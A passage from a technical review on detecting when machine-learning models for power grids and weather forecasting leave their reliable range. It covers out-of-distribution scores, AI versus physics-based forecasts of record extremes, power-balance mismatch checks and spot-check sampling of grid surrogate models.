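All of these scores can be computed without the forecasting model. Others use the model's internal features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs to make a prediction. Training gives more weight to whatever matters for the task, so irrelevant variables have less effect on the Mahalanobis distance between features. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on robot control, the researchers recorded 512 features over 400 runs, calculated their mean and covariance, and added 0.01 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. The matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, and without such a correction, small errors in them can greatly distort the distance. The researchers set the threshold on 100 further runs, by default at the median score, which flags half of all ordinary states. That is tolerable when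 an alarm only triggers slower planning, but a control room could not work with so many false alarms.

A network may also discard the information that would show an input to be new. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, trained networks on nine of ten land types in satellite images and tested whether a detector based on internal features could pick out the tenth. The AUROC was 1.00 for seas and lakes but 0.56 for highways, barely better than guessing.

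Ensemble disagreement is the spread of predictions among M models that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting points:

s(x) = √[ Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))² / (M − 1) ],

where f_m(x) is the prediction of model m and f̄(x) is the average. Near the training data all the models have to fit the same examples, so they mostly agree. Farther away, nothing forces them to. The threshold again comes from held-out inputs. Unlike a distance, this score is in megawatts, so an operator can compare it directly with the error they can tolerate. It often turns out too small, because models of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways. In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), the 90% prediction intervals of a five-model ensemble contained only 85.1% of outcomes during heatwaves.

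Models can also disagree about an input that is entirely familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) regard this as a basic flaw in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that such methods treat uncertainty as novelty, that feature-based methods treat distance as novelty, and that larger models and more data solve neither problem. The first problem matters less to a grid operator than to a researcher, because an operating point close to the edge of stability deserves a full simulation whether or not it is new.

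A Gaussian process is a model that predicts by weighting training outcomes according to the similarity of their inputs, and it calculates its own uncertainty from the same similarities. Caetano, Maciel and Gupta (2026), in *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning*, use a common measure of similarity,

k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −|x − x′|² / 2ℓ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the function before the model has any data and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The variance of the prediction at a new input x is

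v(x) = σ² − kᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k,

where k lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K lists those among the training inputs, τ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes and I is the identity matrix. With a single noise-free training example, the variance is zero at that example, 63% of σ² at a distance of ℓ and 98% at 2ℓ. An operator can set the threshold from held-out inputs or from the largest error they can accept. If the fitted length scale is too long, though, the variance stays low far from any data. An exact Gaussian process is also slow on large datasets, because the cost of training grows with the cube of the number of examples.

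### Why results on images transfer poorly

Most OOD benchmarks come from image classification. A classifier learns a fixed set of categories, such as breeds of dog, and the benchmark tests whether a score can separate images of those categories from images of other things. An image from outside the categories guarantees an error, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. A regression model, which predicts a quantity, can still be accurate on an unfamiliar input. For example, a demand model may extrapolate well to a temperature slightly above its training range. Several popular image scores also cannot be computed for a regression model, because they use the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its categories.

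Results on images also depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. In *MahaVar* (2026), the AUROC of a standard Mahalanobis score ranges from 71% on the hardest set of unfamiliar photographs to 96% on the easiest. Drift on a grid resembles the hard sets at first, since next month's demand differs only slightly from this month's. No date separates familiar days from unfamiliar ones, so researchers also cannot label the test data cleanly.

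A monitor that has data only from January to June will flag much of July as unfamiliar, even though a normal change of season is not drift. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) list seasonal patterns and the lack of large pretrained networks among the reasons why unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect in time series than in images. They trained classifiers on half the categories in each of 13 time-series datasets and treated the other half as unfamiliar. Most of the methods they borrowed from other fields were unreliable, and scores based on internal features did better. Because the tests involved categories, such as types of hand movement, they offer only indirect guidance for a forecast in megawatts.

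### Tests on power systems

Few power-system studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs, while more test whether a model stays accurate on them. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether researchers tested their method on a network layout, generation mix or operating regime absent from training. The paper meets this requirement by testing on a 500-bus network (a bus is a connection point) after training on smaller ones. It measures the error on that network but does not test whether a monitor would have flagged the network as new. Caetano and colleagues likewise tested their Gaussian process on combinations of two and three line outages that were absent from its training data. The model found over 98% of voltage violations, but they did not test whether its variance was higher where its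 predictions were worse.

Zhang's study comes closest to a direct test. It simulates a 907-bus low-voltage network and a controller that learned by trial and error, then introduces load surges, solar dropouts, price spikes, false sensor readings, and real demand and weather data from elsewhere. Classical scores on the controller's internal features reached an AUROC of about 0.97, and ensembles of 5 to 11 models did about as well or slightly better.

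In *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026) tested a method on operating data from ELES, Slovenia's transmission operator. The method looks up similar past states to estimate how long a fault can last before generators fall out of step, and it gives no answer unless the archive contains a state with exactly the same lines switched on. It could answer for 73.47% of the recorded faults, or 56.34% when it could use only states from before the one in question. They counted a state as unsafe if any fault had to be cleared within 200 milliseconds, and sent it for full simulation if the estimate was below that limit or missing. This caught 97.5% of unsafe states but also sent roughly 54% of the safe ones for simulation. This false-alarm rate was 2.6% on a standard 39-bus test network where the lines never changed.

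In *Uncertainty-Aware Stability Analysis of IBR-dominated Power System with Neural Networks*, Humblot-Renaux, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained up to 100 networks to predict whether one or two inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, would remain stable. When the networks' average predicted probability fell between two thresholds, they used a physical simulation instead. They chose the thresholds on validation data so that no unstable case was classified as stable and at least 20% of cases went to simulation. On test data, the 100-network ensemble sent 20 to 21% of cases to simulation and misclassified no unstable case as stable. A single network under the same rule still misclassified some, including 32 in one part of the test data. The test cases came from the same ranges of voltage and power as the training cases, so these results don't show how the ensemble handles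 inputs outside those ranges.

| Test system | Score | Detected | False alarms or referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated low-voltage network | Mahalanobis distance in internal features | 95% of unfamiliar cases | 8.4% of familiar cases |
| Simulated low-voltage network | Disagreement among 11 models | 95% of unfamiliar cases | 5.8% of familiar cases |
| Slovenian grid | Same lines in service, then nearest neighbours | 97.5% of unsafe states | About 54% of safe states |
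| 39-bus test network | Same lines in service, then nearest neighbours | 94.5% of unsafe states | 2.6% of safe states |
| One or two inverters | Average of 100 networks | All unstable cases | 20–21% of all cases sent to simulation |

Only the first two rows measure unfamiliar cases, and the others measure dangerous ones. Other studies don't establish how well unfamiliar cases can be detected. *Learning to Test* (2026) reports a rejection rate near its target when the data had not shifted and close to 100% under a strong shift, but that shift was in the proportion of unstable cases. In *Enhancing credibility of transient stability assessment* (2026), accuracy on a simplified provincial grid rose from 97.58% to 98.35% after researchers flagged doubtful cases, simulated them and retrained the model. That gain combines the effects of flagging and retraining.

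### Harmless novelty and invisible change

An input can be unfamiliar in ways that don't affect the prediction. In the Slovenian data, every line whose status changed belonged to a neighbouring country's grid. When Cerar and colleagues tested samples of the data without requiring identical lines, the average error fell, although the largest error rose by 4.5 to 22%. Much of the novelty that had prevented an answer was therefore harmless, but perhaps not all of it. Distance also didn't predict error consistently. Withholding the estimates with the most distant neighbours lowered the average error on the Slovenian grid, but on the 39-bus network it worked slightly worse than withholding estimates at random.

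Zhang's results show even more clearly that novelty and harm are different. The classical scores that detected unfamiliar cases well had rank correlations of about −0.2 with the controller's loss of performance, and the values varied enough between trained models that the true correlation may be zero. The correlation was 0.61 for disagreement within the ensemble, which estimated the future cost of the controller's actions. Its disagreement therefore concerned the consequences of a decision, while the classical scores measured only how unusual the situation was.

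Zhang also sets the alarm threshold in a second way, using states in which the controller performed much worse than a reference method. If the operator accepts missing 5% of such states, the threshold is the score that 5% of them fall below. This ties the alarm to poor performance, but it requires known bad cases and does not limit false alarms.

These scores cannot detect a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, whatever the threshold. After training, each score depends only on the input x, so the alarm rate, the probability that s(X) exceeds the threshold, depends only on P(X). The same is true of ensemble disagreement and Gaussian-process variance, since neither uses new outcomes.

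This limit doesn't apply to the two-variable example because yesterday's demand is one of today's inputs. A model that ranks transformers by risk has no comparable input.

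## Record-breaking weather as a test of whether unfamiliar means unreliable

Forecasts of demand, wind power and solar output all start from a weather forecast. Physics-based weather models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most average scores. Meteorologists have also tested AI models on heat, cold and wind beyond anything in the training data for the same place and month. These tests cover far more cases than the power-system studies of OOD scores, so they are a better guide to whether a model loses accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

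### AI models fall short on record days

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They had posted a first version in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model, to find the most extreme values for each grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the training data. A value over land in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if it went beyond those extremes. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell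 and time counted separately, so one heatwave could produce many records.

Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at nearly every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), especially short ones. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

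Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says they behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the most extreme values in their training data. The researchers expected AI models that forecast probabilities to share the problem, because those models learn from the same historical data.

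### Even a perfect average is too low on record days

All three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give one number for each place and time. Messori and colleagues note that developers often train such models to minimise either squared or absolute errors. Minimising squared errors pushes the forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, and minimising absolute errors towards their median, the value that half of them exceed.

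Suppose that the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The average and the median of a bell curve are the same, so a perfect deterministic model of either kind would forecast 38°C, and over all such days its errors would average zero. Now keep only the days that turned out hotter than 40°C. The forecast was more than 2°C too low on every one of them. The average temperature of the days above a threshold u is

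E[Y given Y > u] = 38 + φ(u − 38) / (1 − Φ(u − 38)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Their average temperature | Average shortfall of the 38°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 39°C | 15.9% | 39.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Above 40°C | 2.3% | 40.4°C | 2.4°C |
| Above 41°C | 0.13% | 41.3°C | 3.3°C |

The shortfall grows by roughly 0.9°C for each degree added to the threshold, even though this forecast has no ceiling. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Beyond the record* that, for fixed forecast information, raising the threshold can never shrink the shortfall. Errors that grow with the margin are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. The perfect model would also predict too few records, because it never forecasts more than 40°C and about two such days in a hundred exceed that.

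This arithmetic does not fully explain why HRES did better. HRES is a single simulation of one possible course of the weather. If it were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would exceed 40°C about as often as the real weather does, but usually on the wrong days. On the days that did exceed 40°C, it would still average 38°C. Either the AI models fell short of a perfect average, or HRES had some other advantage, such as better information about those days, a tendency to forecast higher temperatures or an easier reference to match.

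### Scores that count every day

Judging forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, the honest probability of exceeding 40°C is 2.3%, but an alarmist says 50% every day. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. The alarmist scores 0.25 every day. The honest forecaster scores worse on days above 40°C, at 0.95, but averages 0.022 over all days.

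The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. It ignores how far the temperature passes the threshold. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score takes that into account:

S(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, for z from u to infinity,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, y is the actual outcome, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. It is also proper as long as the threshold u does not depend on the outcome. For a forecast of a single number, the calculation is simple: raise the forecast and the outcome to the threshold if they are below it, then take the difference. With a threshold of 40°C, forecasting 38°C on a day that reaches 41°C costs 1°C. Forecasting 42°C on a day that reaches only 36°C costs 2°C. The score thus penalises both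 missed records and false alarms.

### The replies of June and October 2026

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) rescored the same three AI models and HRES on 2020 weather. It first turned each single-number forecast into a range of outcomes with probabilities, requiring higher forecasts to give higher ranges, and then applied the threshold-weighted score to all cases. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rainfall at every lead time tested.

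This measures how much information the forecasts contain, which is more than a user could have extracted at the time, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored. If fitted only to earlier years, the conversion would give any new record a probability of zero, because it can only reproduce outcomes in the data it was fitted to. They also summarise a parallel paper with Zhang, in which all the models started from the same data and were evaluated against the same reference. HRES performed best on observed records, but under the threshold-weighted score it did so only at short lead times.

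The October studies tested ensembles, which produce many possible forecasts and so give probabilities directly. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. They measured how deep each record was using the local year-to-year standard deviation of that month's most extreme value.

For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's at the old record and 55 to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it. At ten days, the advantage grew from 2–10% at the record to 26–46% two standard deviations beyond it. For cold, the advantage generally persisted but did not consistently grow. The wind results were more mixed. At two days, three of the ensembles were 16 to 19% better at the old record, while GenCast-mini, a small version of a larger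 model, was 29% worse. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse than ECMWF.

Much of the AI ensembles' growing advantage for heat came from fewer false alarms. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed the deepest of these heat thresholds, and ECMWF's ensemble predicted such events 8.3 times too often two days ahead. On those 28 cases, Google's WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse than ECMWF, even though its threshold-weighted score over all cases was 61% better. The deep cold records are stronger evidence of skill on extremes that actually happened, because all four AI ensembles had lower losses than ECMWF on them two days ahead.

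Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, studied heat in 2022 at lead times of up to five days. At three days, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% over ECMWF's ensemble, and WeatherGen, another AI ensemble, improved it by 21%. A standard statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble improved it by 14%. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The simple correction closed this gap by reducing ECMWF's share to 9 to 16%.

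Wessel and colleagues say HRES's errors on records are small because it is a single simulation. But they also found that HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of record cases. A random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would do so about half the time, so HRES probably either generally ran hotter than the ensemble or contained more information.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

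ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, which provides the starting conditions for HRES forecasts, are both estimates of the weather rather than direct measurements. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The two datasets differ most obviously in mountains, where the finer-resolution operational analysis contains temperature differences that ERA5 smooths out.

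Van Velthoven and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters by changing it while keeping the 2020 forecasts and the selected records fixed. The table gives the root-mean-square error at a two-day lead time for records selected with ERA5.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
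| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat, which model performs better depends on the reference. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scored each model against its own reference, which here would mean comparing 0.87°C with 1.42°C. They also scored the models against a common reference, the operational analysis, and HRES again performed better, but the table suggests that this reference favours HRES on heat. For wind, HRES performs better against both references.

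Weather station readings are a more independent test, although both datasets incorporate them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Still, about half of the record temperatures at the stations were higher than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast.

### Checking a model that has left its training range

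A model's domain of competence depends on its expected error for a given input, and an operator has that input before the outcome is known. Selecting days by their outcome does not measure this expected error, and a monitor cannot make that selection in advance. A utility makes the same mistake if it judges its demand model only on record peaks or on storms such as Elliott.

An operator can see in advance when a forecast exceeds the old record. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' figures, GraphCast's two-day temperature error, measured against ERA5, was 0.98°C over all cases and 1.42°C on observed heat records, an increase of 46%. On the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast record heat, it was 1.07°C, an increase of only 9%. That may understate the error on all the heat records GraphCast forecasts, because requiring HRES to agree probably removed some of GraphCast's false alarms.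 For wind, the error rose 53%, from 0.59 m/s over all cases to 0.90 m/s on jointly forecast records. An alarm that a forecast has left the training range is therefore a reason to check the model, but it does not prove that the model is failing.

A local record may also resemble weather from other regions in a model's training data. Messori and colleagues describe how GraphCast and another AI model predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. Researchers attribute these forecasts to training on similar storms elsewhere in the world. When they trained a different model, FourCastNet, without any strong tropical cyclones, it predicted the most intense ones poorly. A check against each location's training range would have flagged the Dubai storm even though the models had relevant examples. A demand model trained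 on one utility's territory has no examples from other regions, so its out-of-range warnings deserve more weight.

### Wind, calibration and the grid

Wind remains the best evidence for Zhang and colleagues' position. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records under every combination of references they tried. Their grid cells were about 170 km from north to south, and they did not test gusts, which can damage power lines. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat. Messori and colleagues still rank physics-based models ahead on records, but their review excluded preprints such as the October studies, and almost all the record tests it covered used deterministic models.

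The probabilities may also be wrong. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, found that WeatherNext 2 predicted record heat only 0.37 times as often as it occurred. A statistical correction improved the model's overall temperature score from 0.96 to 0.69°C (lower is better), but the corrected model predicted records 1.97 times as often as they occurred. Wessel and colleagues had found the uncorrected model's record frequency accurate to within about 3%. They used the operational analysis and a finer grid, whereas Wang and colleagues used ERA5 and daily maximum temperatures. An operator planning around a stated 2% chance of record heat would need to check such probabilities against local observations.

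None of these studies measured the effect on forecasts of demand, wind power or solar output. Messori and colleagues describe one analysis of economic value, which compared HRES with an ECMWF AI model. HRES caught more extremes and was worth more where protection was cheap relative to the loss it prevented, while the AI model gave fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive. Keeping an extra power station ready usually costs far less than a blackout, so a grid operator might prefer the model that misses fewer extremes even if its average score is worse. Even with a perfect forecast of record heat, the demand model would still have to estimate electricity use at a temperature outside its training data.

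## Checking predictions against physics and against other models

A monitor can check a surrogate model's power-flow answer immediately by measuring how far it violates the power balance, whereas forecasters can't score a weather or demand forecast until the outcome arrives.

### Power-balance mismatch

*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, the study that tested surrogates on an unseen 500-bus network, defines the violation, or mismatch, at bus i as

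Δpᵢ = pᵢ − |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ).

Here pᵢ is generation minus demand at bus i, and the term subtracted from it is the power that leaves along the lines. In that term, |vᵢ| is the size of the voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) between buses i and j, and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth in each cycle and supports the voltage. The calculation needs only the inputs and the surrogate's answer.

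Suppose a generator feeds a load of 0.6 through one line with a reactance of 0.1 and no resistance. Engineers state such values "per unit", as fractions of a base value. With both voltages at 1, the flow is sin θ / 0.1, where θ is the angle difference between the voltages. For small angles, this is very nearly θ / 0.1. If the surrogate predicts an angle difference of 0.05 radians, the implied flow is 0.5 per unit, which is 0.1 less than the load, or 10 MW on a base of 100 MVA. The monitor can find this mismatch without calculating the correct angle, which is about 0.06. On a line with a reactance of 0.01, the same angle error of 0.01 radians would cause a mismatch of 100 MW, so a surrogate with small average errors in its angles can still violate the power balance badly.

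Control rooms already run a related check using a state estimator, a program that combines meter readings with a network model to find the voltages and flows that fit best. Its residuals are the gaps between the readings and the fitted values. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2013), written for the Texas grid, required the estimated flow on equipment above 100 kV to match the measured flow to within 10 MW or 10% of the equipment's emergency rating, whichever was larger, in 99.5% of each month's samples. ERCOT also raised an alarm if the measured flows into and out of a bus differed by more than 5 MW or 5% of the largest normal line rating there, whichever was larger. By that standard, the 10 MW mismatch in the example would trigger an alarm if the line's rating were below 200 MW.

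Unlike state-estimator residuals, which compare a model with measurements, a surrogate's mismatch compares its answer only with the equations and the inputs. It can therefore be calculated for hypothetical cases, such as an outage that hasn't happened, but it can't show that an input is wrong.

A monitor should track the mismatch at the worst bus as well as the average absolute mismatch across all buses. A draft of ERCOT's *State Estimator Standards* (2007) limited the algebraic sum of mismatches over all buses to 15 MW, but in such a sum a surplus at one bus can cancel a shortage at another. Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but can still hide a severe local error. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, the worst bus on the unseen network had a mismatch up to 45 times the average.

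### Results on unseen outages and networks

In tests from 2026, surrogates generally handled new outages on a familiar network better than a new network. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) trained a surrogate of that name on a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid with up to two lines or generators out of service, then tested it with as many as 20 out. The comparison was DC power flow, a standard approximation that ignores reactive power and, like the θ / 0.1 shortcut, treats voltages as fixed. Relative to the power at each bus, DC power flow's median mismatch was 2.85 times GENCO's with one component out and 1.5 times GENCO's with 20 out. Accuracy declined gradually, although both methods had outlying mismatches at 9 to 10% of buses.

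Errors were far larger on new networks. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes failure to generalise across network layouts as a common weakness of surrogates for optimal power flow. The table includes results for GridSFM, a pretrained model from Microsoft. *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour, 2026) tested it on two synthetic grids but could not establish whether GridSFM's training data had included them.

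| Model | Test grid | Mismatch | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO, trained on one 118-bus grid | Unseen 57-bus grid | 49 MVA, average bus | 0.27 MVA on the training grid |
| GENCO, trained on one 118-bus grid | Unseen 500-bus grid | 870 MVA, average bus | 0.27 MVA on the training grid |
| GENCO, trained on parts of ten grids | Unseen 118-bus grid | 11.07 MW, average bus | 2.30 MW for DC power flow |
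| GridSFM, as released | Texas, 2,000 buses | 648 MW, worst bus in the median case | Under 0.001 MW for a conventional solver |
| GridSFM, after training on 100 cases from the grid | Texas, 2,000 buses | 89 MW, worst bus in the median case | Under 0.001 MW for a conventional solver |
| GridSFM, as released | South Carolina, 500 buses | 325 MW, worst bus in the median case | Under 0.001 MW for a conventional solver |

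A monitor would have caught every failure in the table immediately. Other results could have misled an operator. After GridSFM was trained on 100 Texas cases, its dispatch cost was typically within 0.44% of the solver's, but its answers overloaded at least one line in 24.1% of cases. GridSFM also flags cases that it estimates have no feasible solution. On the Texas grid, it flagged neither of the two cases that the solver could not solve. On the South Carolina grid, before extra training, it flagged all 500 cases.

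A model can perform poorly on the network it was trained on if the operating conditions are new. Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on synthetic operating points for Hydro-Québec's actual transmission network, and it did poorly on the utility's recorded data. Further training on 15,000 recorded cases reduced the average mismatch to 3.36 MW, still slightly worse than the 2.90 MW from DC power flow.

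Some surrogates perform well under new outages. *UNION* (2026) reports feasible solutions for every tested single outage on two grids of more than 4,000 buses, with costs within 1% of the reference. Both grids have many generators and alternative paths that help correct line flows. On a smaller 118-bus grid, some generator outages left lines overloaded.

A surrogate can also be accurate in most cases and fail in a minority. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) describes a surrogate that minimises cost plus penalties for breaking voltage limits. When the researchers changed every load and local power source by at least 20%, the median gap between the surrogate's total and the solver's was 0.21% on one grid and 0.06% on another. But the gap exceeded 1% in 26% of cases on the first grid and 13% on the second, almost entirely because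 of voltage penalties. A monitor can check voltage limits as quickly as power balance.

### Balanced answers that are still wrong

In ordinary power flow, the inputs largely determine the answer, so a near-zero mismatch at every bus is strong evidence that the answer is right for those inputs. In optimal power flow, the surrogate also sets each generator's output, and many combinations of outputs give a near-zero mismatch. In the two-bus example, suppose power from the remote generator costs $20 per megawatt-hour and power from a generator beside the load costs $100. Producing all 60 MW locally gives a mismatch of zero but costs $6,000 an hour instead of $1,200.

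Some surrogates also adjust their answers so that generation matches demand. *Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) tested a graph neural network that does this on a 9,241-bus grid, using both ordinary cases and outages absent from training. Total generation differed from demand by 0.25 MW on average, but this showed only that the adjustment worked. The typical error in a generator's output was 56% of average output, and the cost was 32% off. On average, the most overloaded line in each case exceeded its rating by 17.6%.

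Checking line limits would have exposed the overloads, but it is harder to check whether a dispatch is the cheapest possible. Chehade and Zhu study a linearised version of the problem, for which a model can return a proof of optimality along with its dispatch. The proof consists of multipliers, the prices that the optimisation attaches to each constraint. If the dispatch and multipliers together satisfy the optimality conditions, no cheaper dispatch exists. In the full AC problem, however, a dispatch can satisfy the conditions without being the cheapest.

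An answer can also be cheap and balanced but insecure. Suppose the line in the example is really two parallel lines, each with a reactance of 0.2 and a rating of 0.5 per unit. Their combined reactance is 0.1, so for a load of 0.6 the surrogate correctly predicts an angle of 0.06, and each line carries 0.3. But if one line fails, the other must carry 0.6, which is 20% above its rating. An engineer has to repeat the calculation with each line removed in turn to find this overload.

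Suppose one line has failed, but the surrogate's input data still list it as in service. The same answer passes the same checks, even though the remaining line is overloaded. Only a measurement would reveal the error, such as a meter reading of 0.6 on a line that should carry 0.3.

Wrong line data can also make a physical check reject valid measurements. Puech and colleagues simulated a state estimator with inaccurate line parameters. Because it enforced the wrong equations, it rejected valid measurements and failed to find a solution more often. GENCO uses the equations without strictly enforcing them, and its results improved relative to the estimator's as the parameter errors grew. In *Deep Generative Model-Aided Power System Dynamic State Estimation and Reconstruction*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that errors in network layout and parameters are harder to handle than other kinds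 of bad data, and warn that learned estimators can make large errors in unforeseen conditions.

### Spot checks by full simulation

Engineers can't check a demand forecast against physical equations. They also can't check a model that labels an operating point only "stable" or "unstable" this way, because the label leaves out the voltages and generator speeds they would need. Researchers can sometimes prove a limit on errors in advance. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training a classifier that never labels as safe a combination of outages the grid could not survive. Such a proof depends on the network data used, so it can't protect against a line failure that the data don't show.

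Where no proof exists, engineers can run the full simulation on a random sample of cases. If the model is wrong in a share p of cases, n checks will find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one error, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. If 300 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no errors.

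A surrogate can still save time when some of its predictions are spot-checked. The smallest version of GENCO solves power flow on a 10,000-bus grid about 29 times faster than a conventional solver. If the conventional solver also solved a random 5% of cases, the whole process would still be about 12 times faster than solving every case conventionally.

Puech and colleagues suggest using mismatches and limit violations to choose which cases to solve in full. This should find more errors per simulation than random sampling, but it would miss answers that are wrong yet balanced. A monitor also needs some random checks to catch these, and only random checks give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Neither approach detects wrong input data, because the full simulation receives the same inputs as the surrogate.

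### Comparison with a simple baseline

No simulation can supply the correct answer to a demand forecast, but forecasters can compare the model with a simple baseline, such as demand at the same hour a week earlier. If E is the model's average error and E₀ is the baseline's, the model's skill is

1 − E / E₀.

Suppose the model's error rises from 2% to 3% while the baseline's rises from 4% to 6%. Skill (one minus the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's) stays at 0.5, which suggests that demand has become harder for both to predict. If the baseline's error stays at 4%, skill falls to 0.25, and the problem is more likely to be the model itself. This comparison can be made only after outcomes are known, but it shows whether the model is still worth using.

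*Building a hierarchical exchange into a graph neural network for power flow* (Delle Femine, Garin Atxaga and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks, one of which used GENCO's standard design, with an even simpler baseline. For each bus, the baseline predicted the average voltage from earlier solved cases, whatever the current load. On new cases from the three training grids, the best network had about half the baseline's error. On two unseen grids, even the smallest network error was about 4 times the baseline's on one grid and 14 times on the other. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, because it used average voltages from the new grids while the networks' weights stayed fixed, but an operator would have such averages too.

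### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Engineers can also compare two answers before the true one is known, most easily by giving one surrogate the same grid twice, described differently. Renumbering the buses, for example, changes nothing physical, so the answer should stay the same. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) applied 13 such changes to 17 models, 15 of which had random, untrained weights. Every model failed at least six of the tests, and the researchers traced some of GridSFM's differences to a likely indexing bug. The main test counted even tiny differences as failures, but every model still failed at least four tests when the tolerance was 1,000 times looser. Consistent answers don't prove accuracy, since a model that always gave the same answer would pass the renumbering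 test.

Comparing two separate models is more informative if their errors are independent. Suppose each model's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two errors is ρ. The difference between their predictions then has a standard deviation of

σ √(2(1 − ρ)).

If each model's error has a standard deviation of 400 MW and the errors are independent, the two predictions typically differ by 566 MW. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the predictions typically differ by only 126 MW, although neither model is more accurate. An error that is identical in both models does not affect the difference at all.

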